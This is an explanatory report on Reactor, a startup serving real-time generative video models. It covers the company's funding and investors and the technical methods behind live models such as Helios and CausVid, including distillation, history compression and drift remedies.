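# Reactor and the business of serving real-time generative video

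## What is real-time generative video, and what does Reactor do?

Reactor is a San Francisco company that runs other labs' real-time video models in the cloud and sells software developers access to them. It launched publicly on 28 May 2026 and announced $59 million in funding led by the venture capital firm Lightspeed Venture Partners (Reactor, 2026).

Real-time generative video is video that a model generates at least as fast as it plays, while a viewer watches and can steer it. At 24 frames per second, the usual rate for film, the model has about 42 milliseconds on average to produce each frame. The video generators that became popular earlier don't have to meet this kind of deadline.

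### From a finished file to a running model

The user of an ordinary video generator types a prompt, waits in a queue and gets back a file. *The Next Medium* (Ahres, 2026), a conference talk by Reactor's head of go-to-market, lists Veo 3 and Seedance 2 as examples. Their footage can be impressive, but a viewer who wants something different has to start again with a new prompt.

Most video generators are diffusion models, which make images or video by removing noise in steps. In training, developers add random noise to real footage and teach a neural network to estimate what they added. To make a new clip, the software fills a block of video with pure noise and runs the network over it repeatedly, often dozens of times. Each pass removes some of the noise and brings the picture closer to something that fits the prompt. The network works on all the frames together, which helps keep the clip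 consistent because the end of a shot can influence its beginning. It also means that all 120 frames of a five-second clip at 24 frames per second stay unfinished until the last pass. Before then, there is nothing worth showing, and a viewer can't keep the first half and redirect the second.

A live model generates video piece by piece, basing each piece on those before it. Researchers call this autoregressive generation, and most language models write text the same way. A piece may be a single frame or a chunk, which is a short group of frames generated together. Helios, one of the models on Reactor's platform, generates 33 frames per chunk. The software can feed in a new prompt or a key press between chunks, so chunk length limits how often the viewer's input can take effect. Played at 24 frames per second, a 33-frame chunk lasts nearly 1.4 seconds.

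Autoregression and diffusion work well together. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 200 papers on world models, describes the two methods converging, with a few denoising steps producing each new piece and autoregression chaining the pieces. The company World Labs built its research model this way. *RTFM* (World Labs, 2025) explains that the network learned from large amounts of video to predict the next frame from the previous ones.

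Generating a scene this way is harder than generating a whole clip. A flaw in one frame carries into the next, so flaws accumulate and the picture gradually loses quality or content, a problem usually called drift. The model also has to take into account a growing history. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the announcement of a Google DeepMind model, gives the example of a user who returns to a place after a minute away. The model has to refer back to what was there a minute ago, and it has to repeat this kind of computation several times a second as new input arrives.

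All of this happens during inference, which means running a trained model rather than training it. Inference for video takes GPUs, graphics processors that carry out many small calculations at once. In October 2025, World Labs estimated that a naive design for an interactive 4K stream at 60 frames per second would need more than 100,000 tokens (the small units of data that such a model handles) every second. To keep the world persistent for an hour, the model would have to attend to well over 100 million tokens. World Labs called this neither feasible nor economically viable on the infrastructure of the time, and designed its own model to fit on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU.

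Ahres contrasts a batch job, in which a user sends a request and gets back a file, with a live session, in which the system keeps a connection open, streams video and retains the context of the scene. Waiting in a queue only delays a file, but a delay in a live session freezes the picture, so the operator has to keep computing power available for as long as the viewer stays. The general term for this work is serving, which means running inference for many users over a network and handling the scheduling, streaming and billing that it needs.

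### Streams, worlds and live edits

The simplest live product is a video stream that the viewer redirects with words. Ahres demonstrated one that began from a picture of a dog. When he entered the prompt "A cat shows up" while the video was running, a cat appeared in the scene. Reactor offers this through Helios, a model that Ahres attributes to ByteDance.

In a navigable world, the user steers a character or a camera through a place established by an image, usually with some text, and the model generates each new view. Ahres's example is Google DeepMind's Genie 3. Reactor offers LingBot-World for the same purpose. Ahres describes that model as Alibaba's, though its repository credits a group called the Robbyant Team.

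Live editing starts from existing footage. With SANA-Streaming, an NVIDIA model on Reactor's platform, a user uploads a video and then adds effects, removes people or changes the background. Ahres, who is in charge of selling the models, suggested using it for previsualisation, in which film-makers try out the look of a scene before producing it. He conceded that the editing tools developers have built so far are not very good, because the models are still limited.

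Ahres's list of categories has live avatars (talking characters for customer support, training or games) in place of this list's editing category, and he says existing avatars often feel strange. The categories overlap. Genie 3 accepts typed events as well as movement, and Ahres reports that Reactor's users are combining navigation with text steering to make things somewhere between a game and a film.

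### Genie 3 and what Google has released since

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. It turned a text prompt into a world that a user could explore at 24 frames per second and 720p resolution. Parker-Holder and Fruchter reported that these worlds stayed largely consistent for several minutes, with visual memory reaching back as far as one minute. Users could also type in changes, such as different weather or a new character, which DeepMind called "promptable world events".

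DeepMind intended Genie 3 for software agents as well as people. Its researchers gave SIMA, an agent for 3D environments, goals to pursue inside Genie 3's worlds. SIMA sent navigation commands, and Genie 3 generated the consequences without any information about the goals. However, agents could take only a narrow range of actions, and the model handled scenes with several independent characters poorly. At first, only a small group of academics and creators had access.

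Genie 3 is now the older model. Google opened it to American subscribers of Google AI Ultra, a premium plan, on 29 January 2026 (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*). In May, Google extended the service to adult subscribers worldwide and let them base worlds on Street View imagery. Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration and goes live* reports that each creation lasted 60 seconds.

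On 27 October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi introduced the successor, *Genie 4* (2026), as a real-time world model with native audio, better physics and more natural human motion. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the audio includes dialogue that adapts as the scene changes. For complicated requests, a separate Gemini model breaks the prompt into steps, monitors the scene and revises the steps if the user intervenes. Google still describes Genie 4 as experimental and warns of visual inconsistencies in longer sessions.

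At first only trusted testers could use Genie 4. On 18 November, *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its rollout to eligible Ultra subscribers. A day later, *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (gen-ai.news, 2026) reported that developers could also build on the model, at 720p. Genie 3 already had that resolution, although the article presents it as an advance on earlier versions.

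Published durations are hard to compare because they may refer to how long a session can last, how long the scene stays coherent, or how far back the model can recall. Gangwar reports that Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double Genie 3's limit, yet DeepMind had credited Genie 3 with several minutes in 2025. The doubling makes sense only against a limit of one minute, which was both how far back Genie 3's visual memory reached and how long Project Genie let a world run. Google then lengthened Genie 3 sessions to three minutes in November, according to AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026).

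### What "world model" means

Google calls Genie a world model, and Reactor used the same phrase throughout its launch release. Researchers use the term for several different things. Wang and colleagues write the common idea as a mapping, T: S × A → Π(S), where S is the set of an environment's possible states, A is the set of possible actions, and Π(S) is the set of probability distributions over states. Given the present state and an action, the model predicts how likely each next state is. Researchers who share this idea still disagree about what counts as a state.

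In one long-standing sense, the state is a compact code inside an agent. In 2018, David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built a system in which one network compressed what the agent saw into a short list of numbers and another predicted how those numbers would change. A small controller then learned to act inside the predictions. This kind of world model doesn't need a human viewer, and some later systems generate no pictures at all, predicting only an abstract representation of what comes next. Wang and colleagues report that one of them, V-JEPA 2-AC, needed about 16 seconds to plan each action of a robot, while planning by generating pixels took about four minutes.

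Other people use the term for an explicit 3D scene, which is stored geometry that a computer renders from any viewpoint the user takes. The geometry may be a mesh of triangles or a cloud of Gaussian splats, which are small, soft-edged blobs of colour. A wall behind the user stays in place because the stored scene still contains it.

Genie 3 and RTFM have no stored geometry of this kind. RTFM converts the frames it has received into activations, the numbers inside a running neural network, and uses them to generate each new view. World Labs calls RTFM a learned renderer because it learned reflections and shadows from video, without programmers writing rules for them. Parker-Holder and Fruchter argue that generating frame by frame produces far more dynamic and richer worlds than splatting does. But the wall now depends on the model's memory. Ahres recalls demonstrations of Genie 3 in which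 a character looked back and the earlier surroundings were no longer there.

Ahres says he uses "world model" to mean live, steerable video, as distinct from work on Gaussian splatting. Reactor's documentation describes what it hosts as "typically a video or world model", which suggests two different things, while the talk treats them as one. The narrower sense of "world model" is more informative and is the one that matters for Reactor's business. It covers models that generate the next moments of a scene from what came before and from the actions of a user or a robot. LingBot-World fits this definition. A stream that takes only an occasional typed prompt is a borderline case, and what Reactor's publicity calls a "world model" may not give customers a place to walk around in.

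### Who trains, who serves and who builds

In real-time generative video, laboratories train the models, serving companies run them, and application developers build products with them. Reactor is a serving company. Alberto Taiuti, its co-founder and chief executive, described it at the launch as "the critical layer between the model labs and the developers".

A serving company first needs a model. The easiest to obtain is an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that others can run it, subject to its licence. For other models, the company needs an agreement with the laboratory. At its launch, Reactor presented Overworld, which trains interactive world models, as its partner laboratory. Overworld's chief executive, Louis Castricato, said that Reactor's infrastructure helps Overworld bring its systems to developers and users. Reactor's computers come largely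 from Amazon Web Services, which it named as its preferred cloud provider.

Reactor mainly adds a uniform way to use the models on its platform. With every model, a developer's program opens a session, connects over WebRTC (a standard for live audio and video on the internet), sends commands, receives the video as a stream and disconnects. The commands vary by model and might set a prompt, send an image or move through a scene. Ahres put the code for a basic connection at roughly ten lines, but acknowledged that his example was simplified. Reactor charges by usage, at rates that depend on the model.

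At the launch, Reactor said that no platform existed for running such models in production and letting developers build on them at global scale. This was the company's own description of its market opportunity, and by November Google was training Genie 4 and selling developers access to it.

Application developers decide what the video is for. Ahres describes an interactive livestream whose viewers propose what should happen next and vote on it. The application collects the votes and sends the winning proposal as the next prompt to the model, which generates what follows. An audience member asked whether anything checks a generated simulation against a set of rules, as a training exercise for doctors might require. Ahres answered that Reactor does not supply such checks and that developers build them on top of the platform.

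## Who has invested in Reactor, and what has been disclosed?

By October 2026, Reactor had raised $74 million from eight named investors and some unnamed ones. Its announcements don't include a valuation or revenue figure. Readers can work out roughly when the named investors put money in, but not what share of the company they received.

### The founders and the first year

Alberto Taiuti founded Reactor in 2025 with Bryce Schmidtchen, its chief technology officer. They met at Apple, according to *The Developer Platform for World Models* (2026), in which the venture firm Lightspeed explained its investment. Both worked on video models and infrastructure on the early team for the Vision Pro, Apple's mixed-reality headset. Rendering for a headset is closer to serving live video than to producing finished clips, because the view has to be redrawn as the wearer's head moves, and the wearer notices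 a late frame at once.

Taiuti later co-founded Luma AI, which makes 3D and video generation tools, and became its chief technology officer. Schmidtchen specialised in computer vision for headsets and in kernel optimisation, which means rewriting the small programs that run on a GPU to make them faster. At the launch, Reactor said its other engineers and researchers had come from Apple, Netflix, Meta, Google, Adobe, Microsoft and Replicate. Replicate's business is probably the closest to Reactor's, since it runs other people's models for developers. Reactor did not say how many people it employs.

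Reactor's exact founding date is uncertain. AI Engineer's *Reactor* (2026), a conference directory entry, and Lightspeed's *Reactor*, a page in the firm's portfolio, give only the year. Only the NeuronFeed directory gives a month, August 2025, but its entry is unsigned and undated.

Lightspeed co-led Reactor's seed round, a startup's first sizeable outside investment. The firm wrote on 28 May 2026 that six months had passed since then, so the round probably took place around November 2025. Neither Lightspeed's essay nor Reactor's launch release names the other co-leader.

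Reactor then developed its product publicly for several months, although it was officially still in stealth, meaning that it was working without publicity. In its changelog, Reactor (2026) says that its new documentation site replaced an older one on 10 January 2026. It released a software kit for Python programmers on 16 February. On 10 March it added Helios, which it called "Reactor's first interactive real-time video generation model". Helios was the first such model on the platform, but Reactor did not train it.

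The product was changing quickly. Between 3 February and 29 March, Reactor marked five updates as breaking, meaning developers had to change their code to keep it working. After the 26 March update, older versions of the software kit could no longer connect. On 8 May the company labelled the platform a beta and warned that its prices and programming interfaces might change. It began showing prices in dollars on 18 May, ten days before the public launch. Investors in the next round, the Series A, backed a platform that had offered its first interactive video model for less than three months.

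### What the $59 million covers

Reactor's $59 million combines its seed round and its Series A, according to Lightspeed's essay and AI Engineer's directory entry. A Series A is usually a startup's first large round after the seed, and it typically pays for turning an early product into a business. Some accounts, including NeuronFeed's, mistakenly describe the whole $59 million as the Series A. The mistake is easy to make because Lightspeed's essay is subtitled "Our Series A in Reactor". Reactor's own release announced "$59 million in funding" without naming any rounds.

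The Series A was therefore smaller than $59 million, but neither Reactor nor Lightspeed has said by how much. Using the full sum to compare it with other companies' Series A rounds would overstate its size. Reactor had also received some of the money in 2025, so it gained less than $59 million in May.

Press coverage also made it unclear who led the investment. The headline of Variety's *Real-Time AI Video Startup Reactor, Founded by Ex-Apple Engineers, Raises $59 Million* (2026) credits the money to "Jeffrey Katzenberg's WndrCo and Others". Katzenberg, who co-founded the film studio DreamWorks, is the best-known person involved, but Lightspeed was the lead investor. Reactor's statement that Lightspeed led the funding is itself slightly simplified, because Lightspeed shared the lead in the seed round.

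| Organisation | Part in the financing | Other role |
|---|---|---|
| Lightspeed Venture Partners | Co-led the seed and led the Series A | None stated |
| WndrCo | Invested in the $59 million, round not stated | Its founding partner, Katzenberg, is a board observer |
| Amplify Partners, Sky9 Capital, FPV Ventures, Abstract Ventures | Invested in the $59 million, rounds not stated | None stated |
| NVentures, Nvidia's venture capital arm | Joined the Series A, according to the October announcement | Nvidia makes chips that Reactor uses |
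| Sapphire Ventures | Joined the Series A, according to the October announcement | None stated |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | Not on Reactor's list of investors | Preferred cloud provider |

Reactor's release leaves Abstract Ventures out of its opening list of investors and names the firm only in the company description at the end.

### Katzenberg and Amazon

TVBEurope, a trade publication, describes WndrCo as Katzenberg's holding company. When WndrCo invested, Reactor said Katzenberg would join as a board observer. An observer attends board meetings and usually receives the same papers as the directors, but has no vote. The exact rights depend on a contract, which Reactor has not published. Lead investors often take a board seat, but Reactor's release does not list its directors, so it is unclear whether anyone from Lightspeed has a seat.

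The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Katzenberg is starting a company to train its own video models and sell them to film-makers. That company could supply Reactor if it made live models, or compete with Reactor if it served them itself. Boards commonly ask an observer to leave when such a conflict arises, but there is no public sign that one has arisen.

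In its launch release, Reactor described AWS as a strategic partner that supplies computing power and helps it reach customers. Amazon also published the release on its own press site. Reactor did not call AWS an investor, though the AWS executive it quoted, Jason Bennett, is global head of startups and venture capital. Reactor did not disclose how much computing power it had agreed to buy or whether it receives a discount.

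Nexithon Technologies' *A World Model Answers in 40 Milliseconds. The Average Stack Takes 400* (2026) reports that Reactor has secured hundreds of Nvidia chips through AWS and a second cloud company, Nebius, so "preferred" does not mean exclusive.

### The October addition

Reactor kept adding to its platform over the summer. By 28 August, when AI Engineer checked its entry on Reactor, the catalogue included LTX, for talking avatars with synchronised speech, and Happy Oyster, which generates a world frame by frame as the user moves. Reactor had also supported a project to reproduce Dreamer4, a world-model research system, and release the resulting model with its training code. The entry does not specify whether Reactor provided staff, money or computers.

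On 5 October, the company announced two more investors. Shao (2026) reported in the *Fortune* article *Nvidia backs startup Reactor as buzz grows for world models* that NVentures and Sapphire Ventures had joined the Series A and that Reactor's total funding had reached $74 million. Taiuti told Shao that the company would use the new investment to secure more computing capacity, expand its team and buy robot hardware for testing its systems.

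The robots are the most revealing item. In May, Reactor mainly emphasized media and entertainment, though it also mentioned robotics. By October, it described robots to Shao as a major area of focus. Taiuti reasons that "similar models and similar workloads can also be run on the same core engine". Buying hardware would let Reactor test that on physical machines.

No one has disclosed the size of the new investment. The October total is $15 million higher than the May total, but if both are rounded to the nearest million, the actual difference could be anywhere from $14 million to $16 million. The difference equals the new investors' contribution only if nobody else invested between the two announcements and the May total included no money from either new investor.

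That last condition is in doubt because, according to Nexithon Technologies, Reactor's own launch post in May already listed NVentures among the investors. The release on Amazon's site doesn't mention Nvidia, but its list ends with "additional investors", which could include it. Nvidia may have invested by May without being named in the release, Reactor may have edited its post later, or Nexithon Technologies may be mistaken. If Nvidia had invested by May, some or all of its money could be part of the original $59 million.

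Nexithon Technologies' article is not very reliable on this point because it contradicts itself. It first places Nvidia's investment "on top of the $74 million Reactor had already raised" but later treats $74 million as the total after the October round. Shao's report supports the second reading. Nexithon Technologies also notes that Reactor's October release gave no total, which would leave Shao's article as the source of the $74 million. The omission doesn't conflict with Shao's report, since Shao interviewed Taiuti and may have obtained the number directly from the company.

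### What the funding says about the company

Reactor's announcements include neither its valuation nor the share of the company that investors received, so the amount raised is consistent with a wide range of valuations. A company's post-money valuation, its value immediately after an investment, equals the amount invested divided by the share those investors receive. A $30 million investment values a startup at $150 million if it buys 20% of the company, and at $300 million if it buys 10%.

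The seed and Series A shares would normally also have had different prices, and each new issue of shares reduces the percentage that earlier owners hold. A seed investor with 10% of the company would have 8% after it issued new shares equal to 20% of the enlarged total. According to Nexithon Technologies, Reactor also did not say whether the new investors in October bought shares or used some other instrument, such as a loan that converts into shares later.

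Reactor has been paying for staff and computing since 2025, so the total raised doesn't show how much cash it has left. Without its spending and revenue figures, nobody outside the company can estimate how long the money will last. In May, Reactor spoke of "active customer demand" from studios and robotics companies, which could mean anything from enquiries to large contracts.

The investments show that several professional investors, who could ask for information that the public doesn't have, thought the company worth the price. This is evidence for the company's prospects, but it is weaker than it sounds, because an investment can make sense even when the investor expects it to fail. For example, a 10% chance of getting back 30 times the stake and a 90% chance of losing it all give an expected return of three times the stake.

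Lightspeed's second investment is somewhat more informative than its first, because by then the firm had watched Reactor for six months. It attributed the decision to progress in "hiring, product, and ecosystem partnerships", a list that does not include revenue or usage. Lightspeed also already owned part of Reactor, which gave it a reason to describe the company favourably. Sapphire's investment in October adds the judgement of a firm that was not among the investors Reactor named in May.

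Lightspeed said it invested because research had moved faster than the infrastructure for using it. It cited Genie 3 and two research systems: StreamDiT, which generated 16 frames per second on a single H100, and CausVid, which generated 9.4. The firm said developers had no commercial API for any of the three in May, so they had to run such models on their own hardware or wait for a company like Reactor to offer them. Lightspeed also argued that platforms built for batch jobs would not suit live sessions.

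The argument is plausible, but the lack of a service could also mean that few developers wanted one yet. Lightspeed called infrastructure one of the main bottlenecks but gave no figures for demand. Developers have also gained another option since May. Shao reported that the video company Runway unveiled the first open-weight version of its world model in the week before Reactor's October announcement. Lightspeed's essay ends with a legal notice that the firm has not independently verified information from third parties. Such notices are routine, but they are a reason not to treat an investor's technical claims as an independent test of the product.

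Nvidia's investment in Reactor doesn't establish that Reactor has agreed to buy more Nvidia chips, and Nexithon Technologies found no such commitment in the October announcement. Nexithon does report that Reactor has promised to publish serving results on named Nvidia hardware by 31 December 2026. If those results include the model, the resolution and the number of simultaneous users, other engineers could try to reproduce them.

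## How can a model generate video as fast as it is watched?

Wan 2.1 is an open-weight video generator with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It can take about 50 minutes to make a five-second clip on one A100, an older Nvidia data-centre GPU. Yuan, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *Helios* to show how far ordinary generators are from real time. They rebuilt Wan 2.1 as Helios, the first live model on Reactor's platform.

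Taking fifty minutes to generate five seconds of video is 600 times slower than playback. That figure comes without a resolution, but it is probably for larger frames than the team used. At 384 × 640 pixels on an H100, Yuan and colleagues measured Wan 2.1 at 0.33 frames per second, or about four minutes for an 81-frame clip. Matching film's 24 frames per second would still require generation to be more than 70 times faster.

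The model spends most of that time on repeated computation. Wan 2.1 works on a compressed form of the video, in which each frame represents about four real ones at an eighth of their width and height. The network divides this into tokens and compares every token with every other, an operation called attention. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of comparisons, and the network repeats them all at every denoising step. After the last step, a decoder turns the result into ordinary frames.

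A developer can speed up video generation by running the model's network fewer times, giving it fewer tokens, or saving results it would otherwise recompute. Helios runs its network fewer times and on fewer tokens. LingBot-World, which Reactor also offers, runs its network fewer times and saves earlier results.

### Continuing a video chunk by chunk

Helios makes a long video by repeatedly extending a short one. The network receives a history of finished frames alongside a block of pure noise. It removes noise only from that block, which becomes the next 33-frame chunk. The software then adds the chunk to the history, drops the oldest frames and starts again with fresh noise. This procedure has no fixed end, so the video can continue for as long as computing power is available.

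Helios uses the same procedure for different starting points. If the history is blank, Helios begins from the text prompt. If the history holds a single image in its last position, Helios animates that image. If the history holds footage, Helios continues it.

Within a chunk, later frames can still influence earlier ones, as they do in Wan 2.1. Yuan and colleagues kept this arrangement because changing how a trained network works tends to reduce quality.

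The prompt acts directly only on the new chunk, since the history already reflects earlier prompts. If a user's new prompt replaces the old one abruptly, the picture can flicker or jump, so Helios blends the two over several steps. The model uses (1 − λ)e₁ + λe₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the lists of numbers that represent the old and new prompts, and λ rises from 0 to 1. This smooths the transition but delays the new prompt's full effect.

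### From 50 denoising steps to three

The slow version, Helios-Base, takes 50 denoising steps for each chunk. At every step it runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so the picture follows the prompt more closely. That makes 100 runs per chunk. The fast version, Helios-Distilled, takes three steps and runs the network once per step.

Distillation makes the reduction possible. Developers use a slow model as the teacher and train a student model to get similar results in fewer steps. Helios and most other live models use a form called distribution matching distillation (DMD), which trains the student to produce the kind of video the teacher would produce, without requiring it to copy particular videos.

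During training, the student turns noise into a clean chunk, x, in a few steps. The software adds some noise back to x and gives the result, xₜ, to two other networks. One estimates how to change xₜ to make it more typical of the teacher's output (s_real), and the other how to make it more typical of the student's current output (s_fake). The software then adjusts the student's parameters, θ, using the gradient

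−E[(s_real(xₜ) − s_fake(xₜ)) · ∂x/∂θ]

where E is an average over many samples. If the two estimates agree, the student's output already resembles the teacher's and there is nothing to correct. If they differ, the adjustment moves the student's output towards the teacher's.

Earlier live models mostly learned from an ordinary generator such as Wan, which makes only short clips. Yuan and colleagues instead chose Helios-Base, which could already continue a video for a long time, as the teacher for Helios-Distilled. When they used Wan 2.1 as the teacher, the student's score on their benchmark fell from 6.34 to 4.75 out of ten.

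They also trained a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real footage from generated footage, and rewarded the student for fooling it. A student that learns only from a teacher inherits the teacher's faults, and the discriminator lets it learn something from real video too. Removing the discriminator barely changed the scores (6.31 without it), but the team judged the pictures visibly less realistic.

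### Why the cost stays flat

A live video's history grows as the video runs. At 384 × 640 pixels, standard processing produces 960 tokens for each compressed frame. A minute of video at 24 frames per second has about 360 compressed frames, so the network would have to process about 346,000 tokens of history before generating anything new.

Helios keeps only a recent window of frames and compresses the older part of the window harder. Yuan and colleagues reason that the next moment's motion depends mostly on the latest frames, while older ones mainly supply the general look of the scene. They divide the window into a recent, a middle and an old part, and count the tokens as follows:

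L = HW × [T₁/(t₁h₁w₁) + T₂/(t₂h₂w₂) + T₃/(t₃h₃w₃)]

H and W are the height and width of a compressed frame, here 48 and 80. T is the number of compressed frames in each part of the window. The product t × h × w is the size of the block that becomes one token, measured in frames, height and width. The team lists its actual settings from oldest to newest, the reverse of the order in the formula. Put the right way round, they give these numbers:

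| Part of the history | Compressed frames | Block per token | Share of HW | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent | 2 | 1 × 2 × 2 | 2/4 = 1/2 | 1,920 |
| Middle | 2 | 2 × 4 × 4 | 2/32 = 1/16 | 240 |
| Old | 16 | 4 × 8 × 8 | 16/256 = 1/16 | 240 |
| Total | 20 | | 5/8 | 2,400 |

Helios uses 2,400 tokens to represent 20 frames of history. With the smallest block size throughout, the same frames would take 19,200 tokens, eight times as many. The token count doesn't depend on the length of the video, so it is the same whether the stream has been running for ten seconds or an hour.

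However, the window of twenty compressed frames covers only about 80 real ones, or 3.3 seconds at 24 frames per second. Helios always keeps the opening frame but discards everything else older than that. A viewer who turns away from a building for a minute therefore can't expect to see the same building on turning back, and the team acknowledges that it did not design Helios for long-term memory.

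Helios also uses fewer tokens for the chunk it is generating. Early denoising steps mainly determine layout and colour, which don't need a sharp picture, so the model starts at low resolution and finishes at full resolution. With three stages, each doubling the height and width, the average number of tokens per step falls to (1 + 1/4 + 1/16)/3, or 7/16, of the original.

Cutting the history's tokens eightfold cuts the number of comparisons in attention roughly sixfold. The network compares the history and the new chunk together, and a 33-frame chunk has about 8,600 tokens at full resolution, so compression reduces the combined total from about 27,800 to 11,000. Yuan and colleagues calculate a 64-fold reduction because they count the history on its own.

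### Drift and three remedies

A fast model is of little use if the picture degrades after ten seconds. One experiment in *Conditional Residual Prediction* (October 2026) isolates the cause of much of this drift. Quality stayed roughly level from chunk to chunk when a model continued real footage, but fell with each chunk when it continued its own output. Such models usually learn from real footage and then have to work from generated footage, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias.

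Yuan and colleagues describe three forms of drift. One comes from the numbers that mark each frame's position in time. Training clips last a few seconds, so a long video soon reaches position numbers that never occurred in training. The picture may then deteriorate, or the scene may snap back to an earlier state and repeat itself. Helios renumbers the frames for every chunk, so the history always starts at zero and the new chunk follows directly after it. The team published no test of Helios without this change, so how much it helps is unknown.

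Colour also drifts. The team tracked saturation and average colour over time and found that drifting videos looked normal at first, then shifted abruptly and stayed unstable. Because the opening of a video rarely drifts, Helios permanently keeps the first frame in its history as an anchor. Without the anchor, Helios-Base's benchmark score fell from 6.47 to 5.51. The video was noticeably worse by frame 720, and the main subject gradually stopped looking like the one in the first frame.

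The remaining form is a build-up of blur and noise, as the model copies and enlarges flaws from earlier chunks. To prepare Helios for this, the team deliberately damaged the history it trained on. In the first two stages, they added noise to 80% of history frames, removed detail from 10% by shrinking and re-enlarging them, and left 10% clean. During distillation, they changed the exposure of 40% of the frames and added noise to another 40%. The team tested two remedies by removing them, and removing this one clearly did more harm. Without damaged history, Helios-Base scored only 4.70 and drifted severely within 240 frames, or ten seconds at 24 frames per second.

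The anchor makes the scene harder to change. *InfinityEdit* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents an editing tool built on top of Helios. The paper explains that anchor frames and stored history tend to pull later video back towards its unedited state, so an edit can come out weak or disappear. The tool applies the edit to one chunk and then replaces the anchor with an edited frame. The anchor's pull is awkward for a live product because a viewer who asks for winter wants the scene to leave its opening frame behind, but that frame also helps keep the video stable.

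*Causal-rCM* (2026) argues, reasonably, that adding noise to real training footage doesn't reproduce the errors a model makes when it runs on its own output. The obvious alternative is to train the model on that output. When Yuan and colleagues tried this with Helios-Distilled, the drift scores stayed about the same and the overall score fell from 6.34 to 6.11. So for Helios, adding noise worked as well and took less compute. But this was a single comparison by a team that had built its model around adding noise, and someone who tuned the alternative with equal care might get a different result.

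### How fast and how good is Helios?

Helios-Distilled generates 19.5 frames per second on one H100 at 384 × 640 pixels, including the time to process the prompt and decode the frames. The best comparison is with the company Krea's live model, which also has 14 billion parameters. It generates 6.7 frames per second on the same GPU and 11 on a B200, a newer and faster Nvidia chip.

The table gives speeds and quality scores that Yuan and colleagues measured. LongLive and Reward Forcing are much smaller live models trained on their own output.

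| Model | Parameters | Frames per second, one H100 | Quality, 81 frames | Quality, longer videos, speed excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1 | 14 billion | 0.33 | 6.15 | Not tested |
| Helios-Base | 14 billion | 0.54 | 6.35 | 6.47 |
| Helios-Mid | 14 billion | 1.05 | 6.25 | 5.95 |
| Helios-Distilled | 14 billion | 19.53 | 6.00 | 6.34 |
| Krea | 14 billion | 6.74 | 5.95 | 3.80 |
| LongLive | 1.3 billion | 18.05 | 5.80 | 6.22 |
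| Reward Forcing | 1.3 billion | 22.13 | 5.55 | 6.18 |

Helios-Mid is Helios-Base with the low-resolution early steps added. The table shows that these steps nearly double the speed, and distillation then multiplies it by almost 19. The team also optimised the kernels for two operations, which cut the network's running time by about 14%. Specialists at a serving company could do that kernel work, but the much larger gains came from retraining the model on as many as 128 H100s. A model like Helios therefore has most of its speed before a company such as Reactor receives it.

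Helios generates 19.5 frames per second on one H100, which is too slow for film's 24 frames per second. It needs about 1.7 seconds to generate a 33-frame chunk that plays in 1.4 seconds at that rate, so playback would keep running out of video. At 16 frames per second, the chunk lasts about 2.1 seconds, and the next one is ready before it ends. An operator has to accept a lower frame rate, use a faster GPU or divide the work among several GPUs.

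The quality scores come from HeliosBench, which the same team built because no open benchmark tested live long-video models. It has 240 prompts and tests videos of 81, 240, 720 and 1,440 frames. Software rates each video's appearance, amount of motion, smoothness, naturalness and match with the prompt. For longer videos, it also rates how much some of these qualities drift.

Helios scores slightly higher than the other fast models in the test. Its total for long videos is 7.08 in the team's discussion and 6.94 in the results table, against 6.88 for Reward Forcing. These totals include points for speed. Without those points, Helios leads LongLive by 6.34 to 6.22. The team also reports that Helios drifts less than its rivals in several respects, but the team's own scores are mixed. LongLive and Reward Forcing both score 9 for staying faithful to the prompt over time, while Helios scores 7.

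Helios had a clearer lead when people judged the videos. The team collected 200 questionnaires, each with 40 side-by-side comparisons, and Helios beat the five live models it faced on long videos. This result deserves more weight than the automatic scores, which the team itself considers only weakly related to human preference. Helios's lead over Krea's model is also too large for the choice of metric to explain. Helios shows that a 14-billion-parameter model can run as fast as models a tenth of its size, but there is weaker evidence that the extra size makes long videos much better.

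### Storing the past instead of compressing it

Most other live models use a different method, which depends on how attention works. For every token, the network computes three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with other tokens' keys to determine how much of each token's value to use. In an ordinary video generator, each frame attends to both earlier and later frames, so adding a new frame changes the calculations for all the old ones.

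With causal attention, a frame can draw only on its own chunk and earlier ones. If each chunk has k frames, frame i can use frame j only when ⌊j/k⌋ ≤ ⌊i/k⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Since later chunks can't change the keys and values of a finished chunk, the software computes them once and stores them in a key-value cache. Language models use the same kind of cache to avoid reprocessing a whole conversation for each new word.

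*From Slow Bidirectional to Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion Models* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) applied this to video with CausVid, one of the research systems Lightspeed cited when explaining its investment in Reactor. The researchers used an ordinary two-way model as the teacher and a causal model as the student. A causal teacher, though seemingly the more natural choice, was weaker and passed its accumulating errors on to the student. To give the student a stable start, they first trained it on 1,000 examples of the teacher's path from noise to finished video. DMD then cut the number of denoising steps from 50 to four.

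CausVid showed its first frames after 1.3 seconds, whereas its teacher took 219 seconds to deliver a ten-second clip. It then generated 9.4 frames per second on one H100 at 352 × 640 pixels. This was slightly too slow for real time, since its training videos played at 12 frames per second.

Yin and colleagues also found that CausVid's videos were less varied than its teacher's. They attribute this to DMD, which penalises the student heavily for generating videos the teacher wouldn't, but only lightly for missing kinds of video the teacher would generate. Helios and LingBot-World also use DMD, so they probably share this weakness to some degree.

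*Self Forcing* (Huang, Li and colleagues, June 2025) identified a flaw in CausVid's training. The student had trained on real footage with noise added, so DMD was correcting a kind of output that the model would never produce in use. The paper's method makes training resemble a live session. The model starts with an empty cache, generates a chunk, stores its keys and values, and generates the next chunk from them. The training software then evaluates the whole video, including the mistakes that built up along the way.

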